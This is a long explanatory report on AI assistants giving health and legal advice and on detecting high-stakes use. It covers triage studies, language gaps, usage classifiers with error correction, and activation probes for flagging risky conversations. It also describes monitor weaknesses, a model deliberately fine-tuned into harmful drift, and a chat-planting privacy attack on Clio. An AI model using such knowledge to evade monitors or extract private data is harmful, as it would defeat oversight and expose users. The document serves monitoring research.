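The free-text answers were often sensible, although they scored worst. For a patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scoring treated this advice as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" and counted it as a failure. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report. In a real chat the patient could reply,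 but the test ended after one answer.

This makes the 52% a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would send a real emergency patient to the wrong place, but it doesn't show that the models are safe. In every format, most responses under-triaged one asthma case described through symptoms alone. The physician who audited the answers disagreed with the original study's assessment that this patient needed the emergency department, so part of the dispute is between doctors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring, because each format produced new answers.

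The objection about answer formats applies less to another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings. In one case, a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 responses when the case described only his symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Both versions used the same answer format, and the laboratory results have no bearing on whether a suicidal person needs a helpline. This looks like a fault in the product, at least in the version the researchers tested.

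### Smaller models and other languages

The open-weight models that leave no usage records with their developers are also a weak point in testing. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared five models small enough to run on a personal computer with one frontier model (one of the most capable available), accessed through Google's API. They asked the models matching questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. One question was whether a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months can stop treatment. Stopping early is dangerous because it encourages drug resistance.

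Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for correct to −1 for actively harmful. The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the frontier model went from 2.00 to 1.75. Two of the small models had extra medical training, but it gave them no advantage in Hausa, and one of them did not answer most of the Hausa questions.

The study covers only 128 responses, so the exact averages matter less than the size of the gap. The second rater scored the small models slightly above zero in Hausa, at 0.18, but also found a large gap between them and the frontier model. The raters agreed much less about harm. Of the small models' Hausa answers, 38% were originally labelled harmful, but this share fell to 25% after the researchers settled on a rule for unintelligible answers to emergencies. The small general-purpose models, such as Llama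 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, are from older generations, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a clinic that ran one of these models after an English-language assessment would have had little warning of its poor performance in Hausa.

### Advice that changes care without being wrong

A wrong answer does less harm if people ignore it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, found that a chatbot's advice carries over into medical consultations. At a large public hospital in China in June 2025, they randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their outpatient visit, which a start-up had built on a general-purpose model and adapted for health. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits to the same group of doctors by patients who were and were not offered the chatbot.

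Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot. Even so, access reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and increased the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Among patients who used it, the researchers estimate that prescribing fell by 27 points and testing rose by 16 points. Patients with access also reported being less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice, though few answered the survey.

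The chatbot's uneven use of cautions in the conversations suggests a cause. It added a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without caution 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' fear of liability, since a bad drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary test probably wouldn't. That explanation fits the pattern, but the experiment didn't test it.

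An assessor who read these answers one at a time might well approve nearly all of them, since warning people about antibiotics and suggesting a blood test are both good practice. The effect becomes visible only across thousands of visits, and whether it is good depends on the setting. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so fewer prescriptions may have been an improvement, and the researchers found no sign of worse health in the following two weeks. The same tendency could do harm where patients already struggle to get the medicines they need.

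### Legal advice

Legal errors can leave a public record. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Such cases show that fabricated citations reach the courts, even through professionals who have a duty to check them. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with an AI assistant or how many false citations went unnoticed.

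They also show only one kind of mistake, the invented case, which an opposing lawyer can check in minutes. If an assistant gives a tenant the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction, the tenant may miss the real one, and no judge will ever see the conversation. People without a lawyer are the most exposed to such errors, and their number may be growing. Chen and colleagues cite research by Shah and Levy, who found that generative AI has substantially increased self-representation in US federal civil courts.

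The health studies suggest where legal advice might go wrong. Someone describing a dispute can leave out the decisive fact, such as the date of a letter, just as Bean's participants left out symptoms. Laws also differ between countries, so a good score on questions about US law would be weak evidence that a model can advise a tenant in Ireland. These are inferences from health, though, and they can't replace measured error rates for legal advice.

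### Advice to children and about them

Children are largely missing from the experiments. Bean and colleagues studied only adults, and Chen and colleagues excluded paediatric patients. None of the health studies described here used an account that presented its user as a minor, so they can't show whether an assistant would notice that it was talking to a child, or change its answer if it did.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined 128 high-risk conversations and found 15 in which the advice was unsafe because it concerned an infant, a minor or another especially vulnerable person. In one, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease, contrary to medical guidelines. The researchers selected the conversations for their high risk, so 15 in 128 is not the error rate for questions about children.

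Results for adults are a particularly poor guide to how a model will perform with children. A normal adult dose of a painkiller can be an overdose for a small child. Advice to go to the emergency department could be medically correct and still not help a twelve-year-old who is home alone and afraid to tell anyone.

### Model, user or test?

How an assessor should respond to a gap between assessment results and performance in use depends on its cause. The clearest studies changed only one factor. In Hausa, a more capable model answered the same questions well, so the problem lay in the smaller models. In Bean's scenarios, performance fell when people used the model, so the problem lay in the interaction between them. In the triage cases, the failure rate changed with the answer format, so the test caused at least some of the failures.

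| Gap | Main source | What to re-assess |
|---|---|---|
| Small models fail in Hausa | Model | The exact model, in the language people will use |
| Crisis banner disappears when test results are normal | Product | The whole product, after each change to it |
| Users miss what the model knows | User and model together | Real people using the product |
| Emergency under-triage ranges from 17% to 50% | Test | The scoring method, before drawing conclusions about the model |
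| Advice is safe in general but not for this user | Model and test | Answers judged against what the user has already disclosed |
| Cautious advice shifts prescribing and testing | Design of the advice | Effects on care across many patients |

Changing how a model behaves could narrow a gap that is described as a user problem, so users aren't necessarily to blame for it. Patients leave things out with doctors too, and doctors learn to ask. A model that asked better questions could recover some of the information that Bean's participants omitted, and one that named a single likely condition, where the evidence allowed it, would leave them less to sort through.

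Suppose the office assistant's provider finds that 5% of conversations now concern health and responds by switching to a newer model with a higher medical score. The newer model would probably give fewer wrong answers to well-described cases. But employees would still fail to mention their other medicines, and the higher score would not measure how often that happens.

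## How can a shift in use be detected across many conversations?

Nobody can read a million conversations a day, so providers look for shifts in use by having software label a random sample and report only the totals. This can detect a shift as large as the office assistant's, to a 5% health share, as long as the provider knows how often the software mislabels a conversation. It can't cover conversations that the provider never receives.

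### Counting conversations without reading them

The procedure starts with a random sample of conversations from a fixed period, such as a month. A classifier, usually another language model, gives each conversation a label such as "health" or "writing". Software then counts the conversations under each label and leaves out any label with too few conversations or users, because people in a small group could be identified. Repeating this for a later period shows whether each label's share of conversations has changed.

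Chatterji and colleagues used an automated pipeline to study how people use ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, an internal tool removes identifying details from each message and separates it from the user's account before a language model labels it. The researchers also ran pre-approved queries in a "data clean room" that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

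Small changes to such a pipeline can look like a shift in use. The original study picked one message at random from each sampled conversation, while OpenAI's later Signals data sample all messages equally, so long conversations count for more. OpenAI notes that some of the shares differ as a result. The classifier also must choose a single topic, based on the last message. If the employee asks about ibuprofen and her blood thinner, then asks for an email to her pharmacist, the email request would probably count as writing.

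Counting conversations by fixed labels only detects uses that somebody thought to list. Anthropic designed its Clio system, described in *Clio* (2024), to find unlisted uses as well. A model summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, Clio identified the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

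Anthropic still uses the system under a new name, Anthropic Insights. Its groups can help a provider discover a new use, but they are unreliable for measuring how common that use is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), and one topic can end up in several of them. Roughly 10% of Claude conversations span several topics but get only one description. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring prevalence and open-ended groups for exploring what each category contains. A provider watching for a shift in use needs both, because the groups might reveal that people have started asking about custody disputes, and a classifier could then count those conversations.

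Suppressing small groups can hide important uses. If 5% of the office assistant's conversations were about health, about 370 a day would concern a child's health. A random sample of 21,000 conversations would include about eight of these, and a minimum group size of 50 would remove them from the results. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users per group substantially in future studies, which protects privacy but makes uncommon uses harder to find.

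### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier can miss health conversations and flag ordinary ones by mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of health conversations that it flags. Its specificity is the share of ordinary conversations that it leaves unflagged, or one minus the false-positive rate. Suppose the office assistant's classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and labels all 1,000,000 conversations in a day.

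| True health share | Health conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 19,900 | 2.44% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 2.88% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 19,000 | 6.4% |

When health conversations make up only 0.5% or 1% of the total, even a 2% false-positive rate produces more flags from ordinary conversations than from health conversations. At the first assessment, the observed share would be almost five times the true share of 0.5%. The later tenfold increase, to 5%, would look like less than a threefold increase.

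Simple algebra can undo the distortion. The observed share is the sum of the correct flags, sensitivity × true share, and the false ones, (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share). Solving for the true share gives a formula from epidemiology, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives in the same way:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

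An observed rate of 2.44% becomes (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0044 / 0.88, or 0.5%. An observed rate of 6.4% becomes 0.044 / 0.88, or 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to labels from language models. It estimates the error rates from a calibration set, a smaller sample whose true labels are known.

The result depends heavily on those error rates. If the provider believed the specificity was 0.985 when it was 0.98, it would estimate 1.06% from the observed 2.44% and wrongly conclude that the assistant had passed its limit. If it believed the specificity was 0.975, its estimate would be negative. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), which tested the formula on simulated antibody surveys, also found that specificity affected bias more than sensitivity did. With a true prevalence of 1% and a specificity of 0.99,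 the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time.

People would have to check about 3,000 ordinary conversations to estimate a specificity of 0.98 to within half a percentage point, and about 75,000 to estimate it to within a tenth of a point. Real calibration sets can be far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often different reviews of a scientific paper overlap. It calculated a specificity of 0.968 from three errors in 94 cases, so the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. That uncertainty was tolerable for the paper's purpose, but with such an estimate the office assistant's provider could not tell a health share of 0.5% from one of 5%.

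Calibrating a classifier also requires people to label chats, which conflicts with the promise that nobody reads them. OpenAI checked its classifiers against human labels on WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share. The check used only 149 conversations, and the human labellers often disagreed, according to The Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post critical of the study. WildChat users also differ from typical ones. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that WildChat overstates programming by a factor of four to seven compared with their broader sample. The outside researchers who studied Claude tested their questions on WildChat first, and some that had worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges. A provider would probably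 do better to ask a random group of its own users to let people read and label their chats.

A change in use is easier to measure than its level. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, a mistaken estimate of specificity affects both periods almost equally, so it nearly cancels out when they are compared. Dividing the rise from 2.44% to 2.88% by 0.88 gives 0.5 percentage points, and the result would be almost the same if the provider had assumed a specificity of 0.985. But the error rates may change if the provider upgrades the classifier or many users switch to another language. Relabelling the old sample with the new classifier would reveal the effect of an upgrade, but not that of a change in language.

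The formula can't make up for a bad classifier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If they add up to 1.05, an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of 20 points in the estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions. The check caught only about one in five known problem patterns and flagged nothing in one batch, and no correction can produce an estimate from that result. Likewise, if a health classifier never flags anything, that isn't evidence that nobody asks about health.

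### How many conversations are enough?

To detect a rise in the true health share from 0.5% to 1%, the provider has to distinguish an observed 2.44% from an observed 2.88%. The standard formula for the number of labelled conversations needed in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two observed shares. The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. For shares of 0.0244 and 0.0288, n is about 21,000 conversations per period. With a perfect classifier, n would be about 4,700, so classification errors make the required sample more than four times as large.

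For the office assistant, 21,000 conversations are about 2% of one day's traffic, and labelling them at Clio's 2024 price would cost about $10. But a health share of 1% is already the safety limit, so to have time to act, the provider would need to detect a rise to 0.75%, which takes about 81,000 conversations per period. A large provider could afford this, but an employer whose staff have 2,000 conversations a day would need almost six weeks to collect that many.

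Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a provider that ran 12 independent monthly checks would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year, even if nothing had changed. If it checked every day and stopped at the first significant result, it would almost certainly report a false shift eventually. A sequential test avoids this by setting a stricter threshold for each check, so that the chance of a false alarm across all of them stays at 5%. The simplest version divides 5% by the number of planned checks. For 12 checks, this raises the required sample from about 21,000 to 37,000 conversations per period. More efficient versions need fewer conversations, and some add up small increases over time to detect a slow rise sooner.

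The provider should also compare each month with the original assessment, not only with the month before. If the health share grew by 0.05 percentage points a month, it would go from 0.5% to 1% in ten months, and a sample of 21,000 would probably be too small to detect any of those monthly increases.

### Signals outside the conversations

Some shifts are easier to notice without looking at the conversations. Suppose a clinic builds the office assistant into its website and sends it 1,000 patient conversations a day. This raises the share of all conversations that are about health by only about 0.1 percentage points, which the provider would struggle to detect even with 81,000 labelled conversations. But the provider might notice that a customer had connected the assistant to patient records, or see the clinic advertise an "AI nurse". Chu and colleagues found hundreds of customised chatbots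 with titles such as "doctor" by searching names and descriptions.

Complaints and incident reports can reveal harm that usage counts would not show, so one credible report of serious harm is enough reason to investigate. They are a poor measure of how common a use is, though, because they come only from people who noticed a problem and reported it, and their number can also rise because of press coverage. An employee who gets a plausible but wrong answer about her blood thinner, for example, has no reason to complain. An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. Case counts in an epidemic have a similar weakness because they leave out people who were never tested, and *From case counts to probability sampling* uses simulations to compare such self-selected data with random samples.

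### Monitoring shared capabilities

A provider that knows how often people ask about health still doesn't know how good the answers are, and it can't test every new use separately. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals monitor shared capabilities, such as summarising, translating or reasoning, instead of each task. Older medical software did one job, such as predicting sepsis, so it made sense to monitor that job. A language model uses the same ability to summarise in many tasks, so a weakness in that ability can affect all of them.

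Kellogg and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write consultation notes and prepare discharge instructions. In each task, the model occasionally leaves out information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the reports, it finds that omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, so it can shorten the input for all three tasks. They suggest screening the outputs frequently with automated checks and having people review the flagged cases.

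This method may help with use drift by revealing a weakness before a risky use becomes common. If the office assistant drops details from long meeting transcripts, it will probably drop them from long medical letters too. Similar error rates can lead to very different harm, since a missing allergy matters much more than a missing agenda item. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need human oversight and their own monitoring. They also note that nobody has a complete list of capabilities or agreed thresholds for raising an alarm. Their paper proposes the method but doesn't test it, so its performance in practice is unknown. The method would complement a usage count, because pooled error rates don't reveal that people have begun to ask about their medicines.

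### Why a test for model drift can miss use drift

Instruments for model drift compare a model's answers to the same questions at different times. Kaplan built one from fixed questions, such as whether a model would accept being stopped by its operator, each worded in six ways. Before looking for drift, he ran a null test, comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to measure how much apparent drift is only noise. The instrument could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. But like a rerun of the original safety test, it would show no change even if the office assistant's share of conversations about health rose to 100%.

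The null test is also worth applying to usage counts. A provider could draw two random samples of conversations from the same month, label both and check that the share about health is the same in each, apart from sampling noise. If it weren't, there would be a fault in the sampling or the classifier, which could also cause an apparent shift between months.

A model-drift test can also miss real drift if its settings differ from those used in deployment. Kaplan trained one small model on medical advice that was partly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan produced this drift deliberately in only two small models, so it may not be typical. But a provider that turned off reasoning to save money would be wise to repeat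 the test with it off.

### Privacy objections and the replies

Health questions are among the most private things people type into a chatbot, and Clio protects them with a series of imperfect safeguards. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that all of these safeguards can fail together. They tested an attack on a local copy of Clio, using invented medical chats as targets. The attacker could add chats to the data and knew a target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and what it extracted was almost always correct. Fewer chats were vulnerable when the dataset was larger.

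Anthropic considers an attack through planted chats possible but impractical. It doesn't announce which period a study covers until afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act, and the planted chats would have to be selected in random sampling and then pass automated and human review. A team at Imperial College London also spent two weeks trying to identify users from published results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit does not rule out their attack. Outside researchers now help design studies, so they or people they know could have the information and the motive to plant chats.

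The attack works on written descriptions, but a provider can track its health share without them. A percentage reveals much less, and adding random noise can reduce that further. OpenAI adds enough noise to its Signals data to guarantee differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the published figures can reveal about any one message. The guarantee is therefore weaker for someone with several messages in the sample. *Clio* notes that such guarantees are difficult to apply to free text. It is probably best to publish noisy percentages and restrict the written descriptions to a few staff.

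Privacy rules can also distort the count. Besides minors' accounts, the Signals data leave out deleted conversations, banned accounts and users who opted out of having their chats used for training. If people delete chats about embarrassing symptoms more often than other chats, the measured health share will be too low.

Users may also object that the privacy protections depend on why the analysis is run. When Anthropic runs Clio for safety investigations, it drops the minimum group sizes and can trace results back to accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff can see those results. Counting health questions requires neither step. An office assistant's provider could promise to keep such counts separate from safety investigations, which would matter to employees who fear that a question about depression might reach their employer.

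### Who can see what

According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), only AI providers can directly see what people do with their tools. But providers leave some of that use unexamined, either by choice or by agreement. Anthropic's published research with Clio left out business customers. Its safety investigations cover some API traffic, but not trusted organisations whose contracts rule out data retention. If a hospital negotiated such a contract to protect its patients, the provider would not count the conversations it covers.

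| Party | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Conversations on its own service, unless a contract prevents it | Use of downloaded copies, and often the product around an API request |
| Deployer | Its own accounts, if it keeps logs | Staff use of personal accounts, and other deployers' use |
| Regulator | Published totals, complaints, and records it can obtain | Most conversations, and any use that nobody recorded |
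| Developer of downloaded open weights | Download counts and public descriptions of products | The conversations themselves |

A deployer can often judge the stakes better than the provider can. The provider may receive only a block of text to summarise, while the clinic that sent it knows that a nurse will act on the result. But staff may adapt a model for their own work without reporting it, as Kellogg and colleagues point out. They suggest rewarding staff who report such uses, which seems more likely to reveal them than a ban would.

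A regulator that relies on published totals can't check them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that outsiders can't try a different classifier on a company's data or test an idea the company didn't report on. The donated chat histories they collected don't depend on the provider's classifier, but they cover only people who agree to take part.

Software on the user's side can also measure use without the provider's help. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that sends each exchange to a second language model, usually from a different company, and warns the user about possible problems. One of its 14 categories is reliance on the chatbot for medical or legal judgement. In a two-week study of 45 frequent users, nearly all became more aware of possible harms, though this did not necessarily change their behaviour. If a large panel of volunteers used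 such a tool, researchers could estimate health and legal use across several assistants. But the volunteers would have to share their chats with a second company, which people with the most sensitive questions might be least willing to do.

None of these methods work for a model that a company has downloaded and runs on its own computers, unless that company keeps records. Kellogg and colleagues want health organisations to log their use of language models in a standard format and compare results without sharing patient data or models. Hospitals already document the care they give, so they could plausibly do this too, but a toy maker running a downloaded model has much less reason to take part.

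## How can a system tell that a single conversation is high-stakes?

When an employee asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, a system has to recognise the stakes before it answers if it is to treat her question with more care. Monthly counts of health conversations can't identify hers as high-stakes. Software can check every conversation with almost no extra computation, but the best-documented detector misses more than half of high-stakes conversations when limited to wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Companies face a similar problem when they estimate whether a user is a child, and they publish much less about their error rates.

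### Reading a model's activations

A second language model can read every conversation and judge the stakes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) warns that this could double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first.

Another option needs less computation because it uses numbers that the first model already produces. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built such a detector in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. It looks for conversations in which a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, such as when a chatbot gives medical or investment advice.

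A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. These depend on the surrounding text as well as the word itself, so "tablets" has different activations in a question about computers than in one about painkillers. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token, and read the activations at layer 31.

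A probe is a small classifier that turns these activations into a score. The simplest kind has one weight for each of the 8,192 activations. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results to score the token, and averages the token scores across the conversation. Training adjusts the weights until high-stakes examples score high and low-stakes examples score low.

The attention probe, which the researchers used for most of their experiments, has another set of weights that decides how much each token counts:

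score = σ(Σᵢ wᵢ (v · aᵢ)), where wᵢ = exp(q · aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · aⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the list of activations for token i, the weights v measure how high-stakes the token looks, and the weights q measure how relevant the token is. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. In one example, the word "jammer" looked high-stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes.

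This takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. These figures exclude training and the computation of the activations, which the model has to do anyway to write its answer. The method also requires access to the activations, which a provider has, as does a hospital running an open-weight model, but a business that uses a model through an API usually doesn't.

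### How the researchers trained and tested the probe

McKenzie and colleagues trained the probe on about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When they asked only for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too much on a few telltale words. So they first had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and kinds of people. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is illegally dumping waste, while another class runs a compost project. GPT-4o then wrote messages that people in each situation might send, in four languages and with varying tone, length and style.

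They tested the probe on six existing datasets that differ considerably from these invented messages.

| Test set | Content | Test samples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with an AI assistant | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, in several languages | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical transcriptions | 604 |
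| Mental Health | Statements about mental health | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

GPT-4o also labelled the test samples, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes rather than more general ones. The researchers labelled some samples by hand, and their labels mostly matched GPT-4o's, sometimes more closely than they matched each other.

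The probe would score a random high-stakes sample above a random low-stakes one about 92% of the time. But a working detector needs a cut-off, and with one set to flag 1% of low-stakes samples, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes samples and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probe's detection rate at this cut-off was low on every test set except the medical transcriptions. On the Mental Health set, the probe ranked samples less accurately than almost every language-model monitor, and the researchers don't know why.

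Some of the probe's mistakes are easy to understand. It flagged a message from someone who had gone through the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it once the researchers removed the word "emergency". Dangerous requests sometimes scored lower when they included jokes or came after a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. A phrase such as "minor wound" could also lower the score when the situation was serious.

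Real conversations would probably be harder to classify. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each sample from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded samples rated 4 to 7 and any it was unsure about. The ibuprofen conversation might well have been discarded. They also made half of each test set high-stakes. This doesn't change the 43% or the 1%, but it hides how many flags would be wrong when high-stakes conversations are rare.

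### One million conversations a day

Suppose the office assistant's provider installs this probe and it performs as well as it did in the tests. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all health conversations, and no others, are high-stakes.

| High-stakes share | High-stakes conversations | Found | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the tests | 500,000 | 215,000 | 285,000 | 5,000 | 98% |
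| 5% | 50,000 | 21,500 | 28,500 | 9,500 | 69% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 2,150 | 2,850 | 9,950 | 18% |

If only 0.5% of a million conversations are high-stakes, more than four out of five of the probe's flags are false alarms, even though the probe hasn't changed. It catches 43% of the 5,000 high-stakes conversations, or 2,150, but also flags 1% of the 995,000 ordinary ones, or 9,950. The best language-model monitor would catch 2,750 of the 5,000 and raise the same number of false alarms as the probe, so only 22% of its flags would be correct.

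The misses matter more for the safety limit. At a 5% share, the assistant has to prevent at least 400 of its 500 harmful answers a day. If harmful answers were equally common in the high-stakes conversations the probe catches and those it misses, and the assistant handled every flagged conversation perfectly, it would prevent 215. That would leave 285, almost three times the limit. For the assistant to prevent 400, the probe would have to catch 80% of high-stakes conversations, which requires a lower cut-off and many more false alarms.

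### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

False alarms are less of a problem if they only cause another model to check the conversation. McKenzie and colleagues therefore tested a cascade, in which the probe scores every conversation and a language model also scores a chosen percentage from the middle of the probe's ranking, where its scores are least certain. They then averaged the two scores. One 8-billion-parameter monitor did as well when it checked only 40% of conversations in this way as when it checked all of them without the probe.

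Choosing conversations from the middle of the ranking makes sense when half of them are high-stakes, because the boundary between the two groups is then near the middle. For the office assistant, at most 5% of conversations are high-stakes, so the middle would be almost entirely conversations about spreadsheets and emails. The researchers don't recommend their selection method for deployment.

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used two cut-offs instead. Their system lets a prompt through if its probe score is below the lower cut-off, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to a language model if the score is in between. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled about 8% of cases, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. They are designed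 to detect attempts to misuse the model for cyberattacks, so they wouldn't flag the ibuprofen question.

Suppose the office assistant's probe used a looser cut-off that caught 85% of high-stakes conversations but also flagged 20% of ordinary ones. If 5% of the assistant's one million daily conversations were high-stakes, the probe would pass 232,500 a day to a language model, 42,500 of them high-stakes. If the language model caught 55% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, the cascade would find about 23,400 high-stakes conversations a day, with 1,900 false alarms. That is slightly more high-stakes conversations than the probe finds alone, with a fifth of the false alarms. But to find 80% of all high-stakes conversations, the language model would have to catch 94% of those it received.

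These figures optimistically assume that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but the probe and the language model may both misclassify the same joke. Both detectors could improve, though. McKenzie and colleagues used models that are now well behind newer ones, and adding as few as 32 labelled samples from the setting where the probe would be used made it noticeably more accurate. A provider could do the same with a small set of workplace chats, if some users agreed to share theirs.

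### When the stakes appear over several turns

A conversation's first message may give no sign of the stakes. The employee's question about how ibuprofen works is ordinary until she mentions her blood thinner. If her next message is "So can I take two tonight?", a detector that checks only the latest message will miss both drugs.

Reading the whole conversation can weaken the signal. Suppose she has also used the same chat to fix a spreadsheet, so it contains 2,000 tokens about sales figures and 40 about her medicines. A probe that averages its scores across all the tokens gives her medicines only about 2% of the weight. A probe that uses only the highest token score avoids this, but a single word such as "emergency" can trigger it.

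The two teams reached different conclusions about this trade-off. McKenzie and colleagues got the best results from probes that use every token, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole context. Kramár and colleagues found that an attention probe raised too many false alarms on long texts, and did better with designs that pick out the highest-scoring tokens or short passages. The results may differ because the teams were looking for different things. A request for help with hacking can fit in one sentence, while the danger in the ibuprofen conversation comes from combining two harmless-looking facts. Neither team solved the problem completely, and Kramár and colleagues list conversations with several turns among the remaining weaknesses.

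A probe takes so little compute that the provider could score the conversation again after every message. But each check is another chance for a false alarm, as with repeated usage counts, so the provider should measure the false-positive rate per conversation rather than per message.

Another approach is to train the assistant itself to connect earlier warning signs with later requests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes such training for suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In tests simulating long, high-risk conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

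### What memory and account history add

Sometimes the fact that makes a conversation high-stakes is in a different chat. In the donated ChatGPT histories, the judge model rated many more conversations as high-risk when it was given what users had revealed earlier. If the employee mentioned her blood thinner last month, a detector with access only to tonight's chat can't identify her question as dangerous.

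OpenAI addresses this with "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs. It keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note about suicidal thoughts could make a later, harmless conversation look dangerous. The summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they would not record that a user takes a blood thinner.

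Account information can also reveal the stakes without anyone analysing old chats. If the office assistant's customer is a clinic, its summary of a letter may affect a patient's treatment, even if the letter looks routine. The employer could state this in the assistant's instructions.

But a system can rely too heavily on an account's history. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a research group at the US non-profit Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* in October 2026. Testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Fowler (2026) writes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that some of these conversations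 lasted an hour.

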